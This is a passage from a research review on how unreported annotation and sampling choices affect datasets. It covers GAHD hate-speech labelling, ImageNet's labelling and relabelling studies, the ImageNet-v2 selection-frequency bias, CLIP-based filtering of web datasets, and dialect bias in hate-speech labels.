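|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Texts that the annotators made up | 2,175 | 46% |
| 2 | Machine translations from an English dataset, plus some new texts | 4,134 | 74% |
| 3 | Newspaper sentences from 2022 that the program had classified as hateful | 3,227 | 1.5% |
| 4 | Mostly earlier texts that annotators had altered to reverse the label | 1,460 | 39% |

The GAHD paper also reports its filters. In the third round, the program flagged 8,056 of one million newspaper sentences, and the annotators started with those it had flagged with the most confidence. These details show that GAHD is a collection of hard cases and that its 42% share of hateful texts does not measure how common hate speech is in German.

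A text counts as hateful if it directs abusive or discriminatory language at a marginalised group, or at a person as a member of one. The researchers note that their definition, unlike earlier ones, includes poor people. Seven annotators, all students or university employees, worked 30 hours each, and two more people joined for the last round. The paper gives their gender, age range, education and command of German, the dates of the work (July to November 2023), the length of the introductory session (an hour and a half) and the pay (over 30 Swiss francs an hour). For a subjective task like this one, Kunilovskaya and colleagues would also ask for country of origin and political orientation, which the paper does not give.

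Annotators disagreed on 208 texts in the first round, and Goldzycher and colleagues traced many of these disagreements to three gaps in their instructions. They had not made clear whether migrants from countries such as France counted as a protected group, what to do when a writer quoted hate speech without taking a position on it, or how to treat calls for violence against an unnamed group. They explain how they settled each point and add that an expert then rechecked the first-round labels. The problem with quotations also misled the students in the fictional forum project, but Goldzycher and colleagues noticed it and reported the rule that the final labels follow.

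The paper also gives enough detail to show the dataset's weak points. Cohen's kappa was 0.83 in the first round and at least 0.89 in later ones, but these figures cover only about 3,700 texts, a third of the total. Only one annotator checked each translated text. For the newspaper sentences, an expert reviewed the 87 that annotators had marked as hateful and disagreed with 40 of those labels, but did not review the 3,000 or so marked as harmless. Reporting only the kappa values would have made the labels look more thoroughly checked than they were.

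### Comparison with computer vision

Hate-speech papers explain contested categories better than vision papers do. Most of the datasets in these audits have a definition. Race and gender need explaining as much as hate speech does, but Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues found that makers of face databases hardly ever gave a source for their definitions of these categories.

Makers of hate-speech datasets also seem to disclose more about their annotators than makers of vision datasets do. In the 2021 vision audit, only five publications gave any demographic details, while Wang and colleagues found dozens of hate-speech datasets that disclosed annotators' age or gender. The first audit counted publications and the second counted datasets, but this alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Age may explain more of it, since the vision datasets are older. Only 23 of the 492 hate-speech datasets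 in *The Unseen Targets of Hate* appeared before 2017.

Geiger and colleagues found that 26 of the 74 tweet papers with new labels, about a third, gave a figure for agreement between annotators. Scorția's count for vision datasets was ten of 45, and with numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. The tweet papers' rate rises to 70% if only the 37 that reported overlapping labels are counted, but comparing that rate with the vision count would overstate the difference.

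How much a paper reports may depend on its publisher as well as its field. Among the tweet papers from arXiv, the median score for reported details was 0.67 for those published by the Association for Computational Linguistics and 0.23 for those published by IEEE, the main publisher of vision conferences. The same readers scored all of these papers by the same criteria, and all of the papers use tweets, so neither the auditors' methods nor the type of data can explain the gap. But each publisher contributed few papers, and Geiger and colleagues hesitate to generalise from them.

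Pay is a weak point in both fields, and an hourly rate like the one in the GAHD paper would be unusual in either.

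## How much do unreported labelling choices change image labels?

Labelling choices can change image labels considerably. In the best experiment on the subject, from medical imaging, annotators made about a third fewer severe errors when their instructions included pictures. ImageNet is the most closely studied real dataset. Its makers asked crowdworkers to confirm labels that an image search had already supplied, and later studies trace many of its doubtful labels to that question. But the makers published the question, so ImageNet is stronger evidence for the importance of labelling choices than for the importance of reporting them.

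### An experiment with labelling instructions

In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues had 864 people outline surgical instruments in frames from videos of keyhole surgery. Four labelling companies supplied 156 of the annotators, and the other 708 were crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one of three versions of the instructions, and the researchers answered no questions about them. The four companies and Mechanical Turk each labelled the same 234 frames four times under every version, producing 14,040 labelled images.

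The researchers compared each outline with a high-quality reference outline using the Dice score:

D = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the area the annotator marked, B is the reference area, and A ∩ B is the area they share. If each area covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. A score of zero means the annotator missed the instrument completely, and the researchers counted this as a severe error.

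| Version | Length | Content | Severe errors compared with the version above (median of the five providers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 slides, 168 words | Definitions and the most common cases | – |
| Extended text | 10 slides, 446 words | Fuller descriptions, counterexamples and uncommon cases | +0.4% |
| Extended text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | The same, plus marked-up pictures and rare cases | −33.9% |

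The longer text made no statistically significant difference, although professional annotators had said in a survey that comprehensive descriptions improve their work. The version with pictures reduced severe errors for all five providers, by 14% to 52%. The odds of a severe error were 63% lower with this version than with the minimal text, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between images and annotators. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossed instruments. Once an annotator had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve the outline.

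The third version also had 515 more words than the second and covered rare cases, so the pictures may not explain all of the improvement. They probably explain most of it, since the earlier addition of text had not helped. If so, a dataset paper that quotes its instructions without the pictures may omit the most useful part.

The type of annotator made an even larger difference. With the minimal text, the median Dice score was 0.93 for the companies and 0.67 for the crowdworkers, and the odds of a severe error were about 90% lower for company employees, other things being equal. This comparison is less well controlled than the one between instructions, because the crowdworkers used different software and each labelled only four images, while each company employee labelled 72 and had more chance to practise. The lead author had also been employed by a company that sponsored the annotations.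 The gap is still large enough that readers should want to know who labelled a dataset.

Rädsch and colleagues also examined the design documents of all 53 medical imaging competitions registered in 2020 and 2021 with MICCAI, the main scientific society in the field. MICCAI's reporting guideline asks organisers to include their labelling instructions or a link to them, yet 76% of the competitions reported none. The researchers had already excluded tasks with a good reason to keep the instructions secret, for example because they would help competitors cheat.

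The experiment covers one dataset and one kind of object. The researchers could also count errors against a trustworthy reference, which is harder to do with everyday photographs because the correct label is often debatable.

### How ImageNet's makers labelled their pictures

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. **Choosing categories.** They took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. "Whippet", for example, comes under "dog".
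2. **Searching for images.** They entered each category's synonyms into several image search engines, often with a word from a more general category ("whippet dog"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After they had removed duplicates within each category, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average.
3. **Confirming the label.** Mechanical Turk workers saw a set of candidates for one category, with its definition and a link to Wikipedia. They marked every image that contained such an object, even if it was partly hidden or surrounded by other things.
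4. **Counting votes.** At least ten workers voted on each image in an initial sample from the category. From these votes, the makers estimated how likely an image was to be correct after any given combination of yes and no votes. They then collected votes on the remaining images until the estimate reached a set threshold. Two yes votes and no objections meant a 97% chance for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat", which is harder to recognise.

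Each image therefore had its label before any worker saw it. Workers could reject the label but not replace it, and they did not know what the other categories were.

Deng and colleagues published the question, the languages and the voting method. In describing how they built the dataset, they did not name the search engines or give the threshold, the size of the initial sample, the exact wording on the screen, or the workers' number, country and pay. Li (2010) reported in slides for a talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, that more than 25,000 workers were hired in 2008 and 2009. The slides also describe a quiz that the team added because some workers did not read or understand the category definitions. For example, one WordNet sense of "keyboard" is a holder with hooks for keys. The team may have introduced the quiz after the 2009 paper, but readers of that paper cannot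 tell which categories the quiz covered.

Reporting such details takes little space. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), which repeated ImageNet-style labelling for another purpose, states in a few sentences that its workers were in the United States and earned $1.50 for going through ten pages of 48 images.

### Confirming a label or choosing one

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) measured how the question put to ImageNet's labellers affected the labels. They used the 1,000-category version of ImageNet, as most researchers do, and drew ten images at random from each category of its validation set, 10,000 of the 50,000 images in total. Researchers usually test their models on the validation set because the labels of the official test set are secret.

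They first collected possible labels for each image by adding the guesses of ten models to the ImageNet label, which gave about 14 per image. Nine crowdworkers then judged each label on its own, as in the original procedure. A label's selection frequency was the share of workers who said that the image matched it. For images where another label seemed plausible, new annotators saw the best candidates side by side, chose one label for each object and identified the main object.

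When workers judged labels one at a time, they accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label for nearly 40% of the images. Even when an image seemed to show a single object, the workers as a group often accepted as many as ten labels for it. They chose far fewer when they saw the candidate labels together, partly because this second task allowed only one label per object. But the researchers counted every label that at least two workers chose, so the count would have stayed high if workers had kept choosing different labels.

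*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of labels that can seem right until someone sees the alternatives. A picture labelled "quill" shows a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" shows a school bus.

Many images contain several objects, which the original question also didn't capture. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from more than one category in 2,156 of their 10,000 images. In 650 of these, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. A picture labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) may mainly show a military uniform, but a model that answers "military uniform" is marked wrong. Every model was at least ten percentage points less accurate on images with several objects, and the gap almost disappeared when the researchers accepted the label of any object in the picture.

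These figures also depend on the researchers' own choices. Models suggested the candidate labels, and the annotators, who were not experts, could not reliably tell similar dog breeds apart. The main object they chose still matched the ImageNet label for about 80% of the images.

### Labelling ImageNet again

Several groups have since tried to correct the validation labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues compared four of these attempts in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024). They found that 57% of the validation images had been checked by more than one study, but that the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the validation set. They attribute the disagreements to differences in the studies' methods and in how the researchers interpreted the categories.

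Some categories are hard to interpret consistently. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the images in that category include small South American wild cats and many tigers. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires, but the images show sunglasses, which also have a separate category. The group asked a wildlife expert to relabel four categories of weasel-like animals. The original label was correct for 68% of the images labelled mink, 44% of those labelled weasel, 32% of those labelled polecat and one of the 50 labelled black-footed ferret. Most of the other 49 showed domestic ferrets.

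The Prague group also found 29 pairs of identical pictures in the validation set, and the two copies in each pair had different labels. Deng and colleagues had removed duplicates only within each category, so a picture that turned up in searches for two categories could enter the dataset twice.

The group then labelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe how they trained seven annotators, gave them related categories in batches, and had them study the images in each category and write a working definition before labelling anything. The group had expected its earlier analysis to be enough for reliable guidelines, but the annotators kept finding cases that the guidelines did not cover. Among the questions the group had to settle were these:

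- **Which objects count?** Annotators at first labelled everything they could find. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the result depended on how hard each person looked. The group changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing.
- **Is a toy gun a gun, and does a face in a mirror count as a face?** Annotators label such objects but add a tag for imitations or reflections.
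- **What does a category mean if its pictures don't fit its name?** WordNet's "ear, spike" is an ear of grain, but most of the pictures show corn on the cob. The group generally preferred to change a name or definition rather than discard images.
- **What if two categories mean the same thing?** The group treats "laptop" and "notebook computer" as interchangeable.

Volkov and colleagues conclude that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They found objects from several categories in 33.3% of the images, compared with 21.6% for Tsipras and colleagues and 14.9% for Beyer and colleagues. All three groups used the same ImageNet validation set, though Tsipras and colleagues labelled only a fifth of it. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their original rule of labelling everything.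 Beyer and colleagues kept the single original label without further checks wherever all six of their selected models agreed with it. A reader who knew only that each group had "corrected" ImageNet could not explain why one found more than twice as many images with several categories as another.

Estimates of the error rate vary even more. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, or 0.3%. Those images came from the same pool as the validation set, so a real difference in quality is unlikely to explain the gap. Accepting any label that seems to fit will produce a much lower error rate than comparing each label with all the alternatives. The error rate also depends on how the category is defined. Every validation image in the category "canoe" shows a kayak, so all 50 labels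 are wrong but would be correct if the category were renamed "kayak".

The new labels have their own weaknesses. The annotators are all from Europe, most are not wildlife experts, and they saw suggestions from models while they worked. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version covering 625 categories, for which annotators reconsidered difficult images where OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. When Volkov and colleagues published the full set, annotators were still rechecking earlier images against the final rules.

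### What happens to model scores

Volkov and colleagues scored ten models on both sets of labels, leaving out images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. Five of the results are below.

| Model | What it learned from | Accuracy on original labels | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Includes ImageNet's training labels | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | Includes ImageNet's training labels | 89.8% | 90.5% |
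| EfficientNetV2 | Includes ImageNet's training labels | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Pictures paired with text | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose model for text and images | 72.5% | 77.6% |

The new scores are higher partly because a model gets credit for naming any of the labelled objects. In the earlier study of 625 categories, one model gained 10.8 points, but the researchers counted every answer as correct for the 4.3% of images without a valid label. They excluded such images from the full study.

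General-purpose models gained five or six points, while the models trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2, probably because they had already learned which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. Beyer and colleagues illustrate this with pictures labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the better models matched it 71% of the time. These models score well partly because they reproduce the results of ImageNet's labelling procedure.

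Relabelling seldom overturns the ranking of models, and many images are unambiguous. In the new annotation, 57% of the validation images have only their original label. Kisel and colleagues found that where earlier studies agreed with one another, the original label was correct nearly 94% of the time, although studies are most likely to agree on easy images. Some of the models' mistakes also remain when the labels are improved. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed 676 supposed mistakes by a strong model on a relabelled part of the validation set. They found that 44% were not mistakes, but about 40% of the rest were obvious errors, such as taking pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle.

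The second point holds when the gaps between models are large. The two best models in Volkov and colleagues' test stayed in first and second place, and the three general-purpose models stayed in the last three places. All five models in between changed places. EfficientNetV2, for instance, was 0.3 points ahead of the largest SigLIP 2 on the original labels and 0.8 points behind it on the new ones. A lead can also change size even if the order stays the same. EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from about 19 points to 14.

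Relabelling also affects estimates of progress. Beyer and colleagues found that each extra point of accuracy on the original labels went with about 0.86 points on their new labels among the weaker half of their models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half. The original labels are reliable enough to tell whether a model from 2020 is better than one from 2012, but a half-point lead between two recent models may come from the labelling rules.

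### Errors that documentation would not prevent

Some labels are wrong under any reasonable rule. Tsipras and colleagues found possible errors of this kind in 2.7% of their 10,000 images, far less than the 22% that contained several objects. For 150 images, no worker thought the picture matched its ImageNet label, and for another 119, nobody chose that label when it appeared beside the alternatives. The true share of errors is probably higher, because non-experts miss errors that a specialist would notice. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) worked with ecologists on ImageNet's 269 wild animal categories and found that more than 12% of the images were mislabelled, with over 90% wrong in some categories.

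Documentation can help readers decide which labels to distrust. If they know that untrained workers confirmed the labels one at a time, they have reason to doubt "black-footed ferret" and much less reason to doubt "school bus". To learn how many labels are wrong, they still need someone, preferably an expert, to check a sample. Fuller reporting would not have prevented workers from choosing the wrong picture. The surgical experiment doesn't show that publishing instructions improves labels either, because the pictures in the instructions helped the annotators whether or not anyone else saw them.

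Documentation is more useful for decisions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun, how small an object can be, or whether a picture may have two labels. A reader who knows the rule can judge whether it suits a particular use. But the documented rule has to be the one that annotators applied. Vasudevan and colleagues relied on a labelling guide from an earlier relabelling project. The experts on that project wrote the guide only after their first review of the images, so some of the labels contradict it.

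Volkov and colleagues have released their labels, definitions and guidelines, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) builds on their work. It had two annotators re-judge each image that had no valid label, and gave them a list of easily confused categories drawn from the changes that the Prague annotators had made.

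## How much do unreported sampling choices change measured accuracy on ImageNet?

The rule for choosing images can change measured accuracy on ImageNet by about 14 percentage points, even when researchers draw every image from the same pool and check the labels by hand. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports this result from an attempt to rebuild ImageNet's validation set. Models scored about 12 points lower on the closest copy than on the original. Other researchers later attributed roughly eight of those points to a statistical side effect of the method the team used in place of ImageNet's unpublished thresholds, which leaves about four for all other causes, including any other unrecorded choices.

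### Rebuilding the validation set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images for years. Some models might have scored well only because their designers kept whatever worked on those images. Recht and colleagues wanted to test for this with images no designer had seen. The test is fair only if the new images are as difficult as the old ones, so the team followed ImageNet's procedure as closely as it could.

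| Step | What the team knew | What it had to decide or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nearly all validation images came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site | The dates: it began with the year after ImageNet's 2012 release, because ImageNet might have used up the good pictures from earlier years |
| Search | How ImageNet's makers had worded their searches | The order of results: it sorted by upload date, because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet |
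| Confirming the label | The instructions, the grid of 48 images and the rough number of votes per image | The workers: nobody could bring back the Mechanical Turk workforce of 2010 to 2012 |
| Accepting an image | Each category had its own threshold of agreement | The thresholds themselves |

The last row caused the most trouble, because ImageNet's makers never published the thresholds. In his PhD thesis, Jia Deng, the lead author of the ImageNet paper, describes the algorithm for computing them but leaves out details such as how he grouped the votes and how many images he used. Recht and colleagues also doubted that the old thresholds would suit new workers, who might judge the same pictures differently.

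They decided to match the new images to the old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who accept an image's proposed label. To measure the original images the same way, they hid at least six of them in every grid, which gave them at least 20 measured originals per category. The frequencies differed widely between categories. Workers nearly always selected pictures of African elephants, but many confused "nail", the metal fastener, with fingernails.

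For each category, the team sorted the original images into five bands of selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew ten new images in the same proportions. If 40% of a category's originals fell between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new images came from that band. The team then reviewed the images by hand over 33 rounds, replacing wrong ones and near-duplicates. In one round, about half of the pictures of great white sharks showed statues or museum models. This review made the set easier, raising one model's accuracy by about four points, so it cannot explain why models did worse on the new images.

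### Three test sets from one pool

The team also built two other test sets from the same pool of 208,145 candidates, using simpler selection rules. Each set has ten images for each of the 1,000 categories. The table shows how the models' average accuracy differed from that on the original validation set, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71. "Top-1" counts only a model's first answer, while "top-5" counts a model as right if the label is among its five best guesses.

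| Selection rule | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the originals' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| Take the ten images with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

Researchers now usually call the matched set ImageNet-v2. Top-1 accuracy is about 14 points lower on it than on the easiest set. The study's convolutional networks, the standard type of vision model at the time, differ from one another by roughly as much if AlexNet from 2012 and a few models of similar accuracy are excluded. Someone who knew only that a test set contained "Flickr images confirmed by most workers" could not tell which of the three it was, or whether a score of 70% on it was good.

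The most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% on ImageNet-v2 and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, but few models moved far in the ranking. Each additional point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.1 additional points on the new ones. If designers had tuned their models to the original images, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Sampling error could not explain the drop either, since it is about one point in either direction with 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in how people had labelled and selected them.

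### Why matching on noisy votes picks harder images

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Ten votes give only an estimate of an image's true selection frequency, which is the share of all possible workers who would select it, and the error in that estimate does not cancel out.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in pile A always land heads, and those in pile B are fair. To find coins in pile B that match pile A, someone flips each pile B coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand will pass, and its record will be identical to that of a coin from pile A. Another ten flips would almost certainly show that it is different.

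Many Flickr search results fit their label poorly, whereas the original validation images had already passed ImageNet's filter. When a search result and an original both get eight votes out of ten, the search result's count is therefore more likely to be too high by chance. Matching the two by votes fills the new set with images whose true frequencies are lower than the originals'.

Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simplified model. They assume that true frequencies in the unfiltered pool follow a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). The originals follow a similar curve with α + 1 in place of α, which has a higher mean. Suppose that n workers vote on each image and k of them select it. The calculation then has three steps:

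1. **Compare the two groups.** To match the originals, the team should accept a candidate with a probability proportional to how common k votes are among the originals, divided by how common they are in the pool. This ratio is proportional to k + α.
2. **Average over the votes.** A candidate with true frequency s gets ns votes on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. With perfect knowledge of s, the chance would be proportional to s alone. The extra α favours weak candidates, and even an image that no worker would ever select keeps some chance of getting in.
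3. **Multiply by the pool.** Applying these chances to the pool gives the true frequencies in the rebuilt set:

rebuilt set = n/(n + α + β) × intended distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × unfiltered pool

Take α = β = 2. The intended mean is 3/5 = 0.60 and the pool's mean is 2/4 = 0.50. Ten annotators per image give

10/14 × 0.60 + 4/14 × 0.50 ≈ 0.571

and forty give

40/44 × 0.60 + 4/44 × 0.50 ≈ 0.591.

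With ten annotators, about 29% of the rebuilt set is distributed like the unfiltered pool, and with forty, about 9%. The error shrinks as the number of votes increases but never disappears. The error for a single image can be small. In this example, a candidate with eight votes out of ten has an expected true frequency of 0.71, against 0.73 for an original with the same votes. The gap between the real pool and the originals was probably much larger than the example's gap between 0.50 and 0.60, since Recht and colleagues expected only about one candidate in ten to be good enough.

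### Measuring again with forty annotators

To measure this effect, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes on each ImageNet-v2 image and each image in a sample of the originals. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the new images, each with a margin of 0.1 points. The new images were therefore selected 4.5 points less often than the originals, although they had been selected two points more often in the votes used for matching.

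Both averages are also well above those of the first study. Engstrom and colleagues suggest this is because they accepted only workers with a good record, put more confirmed images in each grid and paid more. The first team paid 10 cents per grid, while Engstrom and colleagues report paying 23 cents in one passage and 20 cents in another. A selection frequency therefore means little without a description of the workers and the task. Comparing old and new images is safer, because workers saw both in the same grids and did not know which was which.

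The researchers then estimated how accurate models would be on ImageNet-v2 if its images had the same true frequencies as the originals. The average accuracy gap for their models was 11.7 ± 1.0 points before any correction. Using the uncorrected 40-vote frequencies reduced it to 5.7 points, although 40 votes still leave some bias. A standard correction, which repeats the calculation with one annotator left out at a time, reduced it to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave the final figure of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Each method accounts for at least half of the original gap.

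After the correction, each point of accuracy gained on the original images goes with 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new ones, so newer models no longer have a clear advantage on the new images. There is still no sign that they do worse there, as they would if designers had tuned them to the original validation set.

Because the new votes came from different workers, Engstrom and colleagues looked for the same bias in the first team's votes. When they matched images using only five votes each, the accuracy gap grew from about 12 points to 14. They also matched images on five votes and checked the result against the remaining votes. The rebuilt set had the same average frequency as the originals, 0.71, in the votes used for matching, but 0.69 in the remaining votes. These tests confirm the direction of the bias, but ten votes per image are too few to establish its full size.

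### Explanations for the rest of the gap

Engstrom and colleagues name two further sources of bias that their correction does not cover. First, some workers tick more boxes than others regardless of what the images show, which adds noise. Second, two groups of workers had to approve the original images, one when the images were first added to ImageNet and another years later, while only the later group had to approve the new images.

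In a later reply, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label for about 48% of ImageNet-v2 images but only 16% of the original ImageNet images. The accuracy of the 315 models they tested was roughly 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original set. When they counted any valid label as correct, the gap was between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point.

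The difference between 48% and 16% is probably exaggerated, because the labels for the two sets come from separate relabelling projects. Anzaku and colleagues used Beyer and colleagues' labels for the originals, and these give far fewer images several labels than Volkov and colleagues' labels do for the same pictures. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues examined 1,000 images from each set and found much closer shares with several labels, 34.4% for ImageNet-v2 and 30.0% for the originals. Workers may also be less likely to select a cluttered picture, in which case this explanation overlaps with the one about selection frequency, and adding the two effects together would count part of the difference twice. Anzaku and colleagues also find that some difference remains between images with the same number of labels.

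Shankar and colleagues also asked trained people to classify images from both sets. On the 590 object categories, people were 4% more accurate than the best model on the original images and 11% more accurate on ImageNet-v2. Whatever makes the new images harder therefore affects models more than it affects trained people.

Some images that seem hard are mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) examined the ImageNet-v2 images that all 66 models in one group got wrong. According to an independent relabelling, 67% of them had a wrong label, although Recht and colleagues had reviewed every image. Mislabelling does not explain the accuracy gap between ImageNet-v2 and the original validation set, because the original set has much the same problem. Guo puts the share of wrong labels there at 61% among the images that all 66 models got wrong, compared with 11% overall.

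Guo's result matters more for benchmarks whose makers deliberately keep the images that models fail on. ImageNet-Hard, for example, contains pictures that CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, misclassified in all 324 crops. Its makers published this rule and removed many doubtful labels. Using Volkov and colleagues' labels, Guo still found that 32% of the images ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

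### What better records would have settled

If ImageNet's makers had published every threshold and the full algorithm, Recht and colleagues could have applied the original rule to the new candidates. Ten votes per image would have been just as noisy, but images that passed by luck would have entered both sets at the same rate, so this noise would not have made the new set harder. That assumes a similar pool and workers who still voted as they had in 2010, which the team had reason to doubt. Even so, the eight points that Engstrom and colleagues explain are partly a consequence of the missing thresholds, because Recht's team would have had less need to match on estimated frequencies if it had known them.

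The original workers' votes would also have helped, especially those on rejected candidates. They would have shown how much lower the old candidate pool scored than the accepted images, and comparing them with newer votes on the same pictures would have shown how much the workers' standards had changed. Engstrom and colleagues could trace the bias in ImageNet-v2 partly because they had its individual votes.

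Better records would not remove the noise in the votes. An image with eight votes out of ten may have a true frequency of 0.6 or 0.9, however carefully someone documents the vote. Researchers can collect more votes, or keep some out of the matching and use them as a check, and neither remedy depends on ImageNet's documentation. The remaining 3.6 points may include changes in the workers and the photographs, or a small amount of tuning to the old images, so they do not measure the effect of poor records.

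Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, for which they had better records than for ImageNet. The labelling instructions are public, and the team could trace every picture to its search keyword because each had an exact copy in the larger collection it came from. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on the new test set. Two of the researchers did the work of the original annotators and reviewers, and the written instructions could not guarantee that they would make the same choices.

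### Filtering thresholds in web-scale datasets

Nobody can collect ten votes on each of several billion pictures, so the makers of the largest image datasets leave most of the selection to software. They gather images and their accompanying text from the web, use CLIP to score how well each text fits its image, and discard every pair below a cut-off. *ReSpec* (2025) describes this as common practice, citing cut-offs of 0.3 for the image dataset LAION-400M and 0.26 for the video dataset Koala. Even when a cut-off is reported, readers can't tell from it which pictures were discarded.

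Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind could investigate this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* because they had the unfiltered data. They collected WebLI-100B, a set of 100 billion image-text pairs, removing only harmful images and personal information. They then used a CLIP model to filter it to 5 billion pairs, all with English text. In describing this filtered dataset, they name the CLIP model and the number of pairs kept but do not give a cut-off score. They also trained their own filter and adjusted its threshold until it kept the same number of pairs.

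Researchers found that the filters they tested on image-text pairs remove a disproportionate share of the images that show different cultural contexts, even when the starting set has 100 billion pairs. Part of the loss may come from keeping only English text, which earlier studies had linked to weaker cultural coverage. When the researchers increased the unfiltered data from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, scores on established benchmarks such as ImageNet did not improve significantly, but scores did improve on tests of cultural diversity, including one in which a model must identify where in the world a photograph was taken. A laboratory that chose its filter by ImageNet accuracy could therefore easily miss this loss.

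*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of another large collection, DataComp CommonPool, offers similar evidence. It found that filtering with CLIP removed items from some demographic groups at higher rates than others, including groups that were already under-represented. These rates are estimates because the auditors had to infer which group each item belonged to.

*MONET* (2026), which presents a dataset for training image generators, reports that its safety filters removed 1.29 million images that an earlier safety review of one of its sources had flagged, and another 1.19 million that at least one of several detectors classified as unsafe. Together these were 2.1% of the pool, and 118.6 million images remained. One of the detectors is internal, so outsiders cannot repeat that step. The filtering accepted some false alarms to miss fewer harmful images, and the totals do not show how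 many harmless images it removed.

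## How do labelling and sampling choices change what a hate-speech dataset measures?

The wording of annotation instructions and the method of finding posts can both greatly change a hate-speech dataset. In one experiment, detailed rules raised agreement between annotators from a little above chance to a level that many researchers would accept. In one of the field's most widely used datasets, two people wrote 65% of the hateful tweets, so a model could score well by learning to recognise those two people. Annotators' beliefs are strongly related to how they rate some kinds of post, while their race seems to matter much less.

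### Dialect and offensiveness

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of crowdworker-labelled tweets in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. The Davidson dataset has about 25,000 tweets, labelled "hate speech", "offensive" or neither. The Founta dataset has about 100,000, labelled "hateful", "abusive", "spam" or none of these. The researchers used a program to estimate from each tweet's words how likely it was to be in African American English, a dialect used by many, but not all, Black Americans and by some other people.

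The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more often annotators had labelled it offensive or abusive. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta dataset. The correlations for hate speech were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively. Anyone who later merges hate speech and milder abuse into one category therefore includes the labels most strongly correlated with dialect.

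Models trained on these labels repeated the pattern. The Davidson model flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. The Founta model wrongly flagged 26% of tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in English typical of white users.

These figures don't prove that annotators misjudged the dialect. The Davidson team found its tweets by searching for about 1,000 terms from an online list of hate speech, which may have brought in an unusual selection of African American English. The researchers also had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. A further experiment tested the labelling more directly by having Mechanical Turk workers judge 1,351 tweets from the two datasets. Each tweet received five judgements in each of three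 groups. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the writer's likely race.

| Share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English | Tweet only | Dialect shown | Race considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

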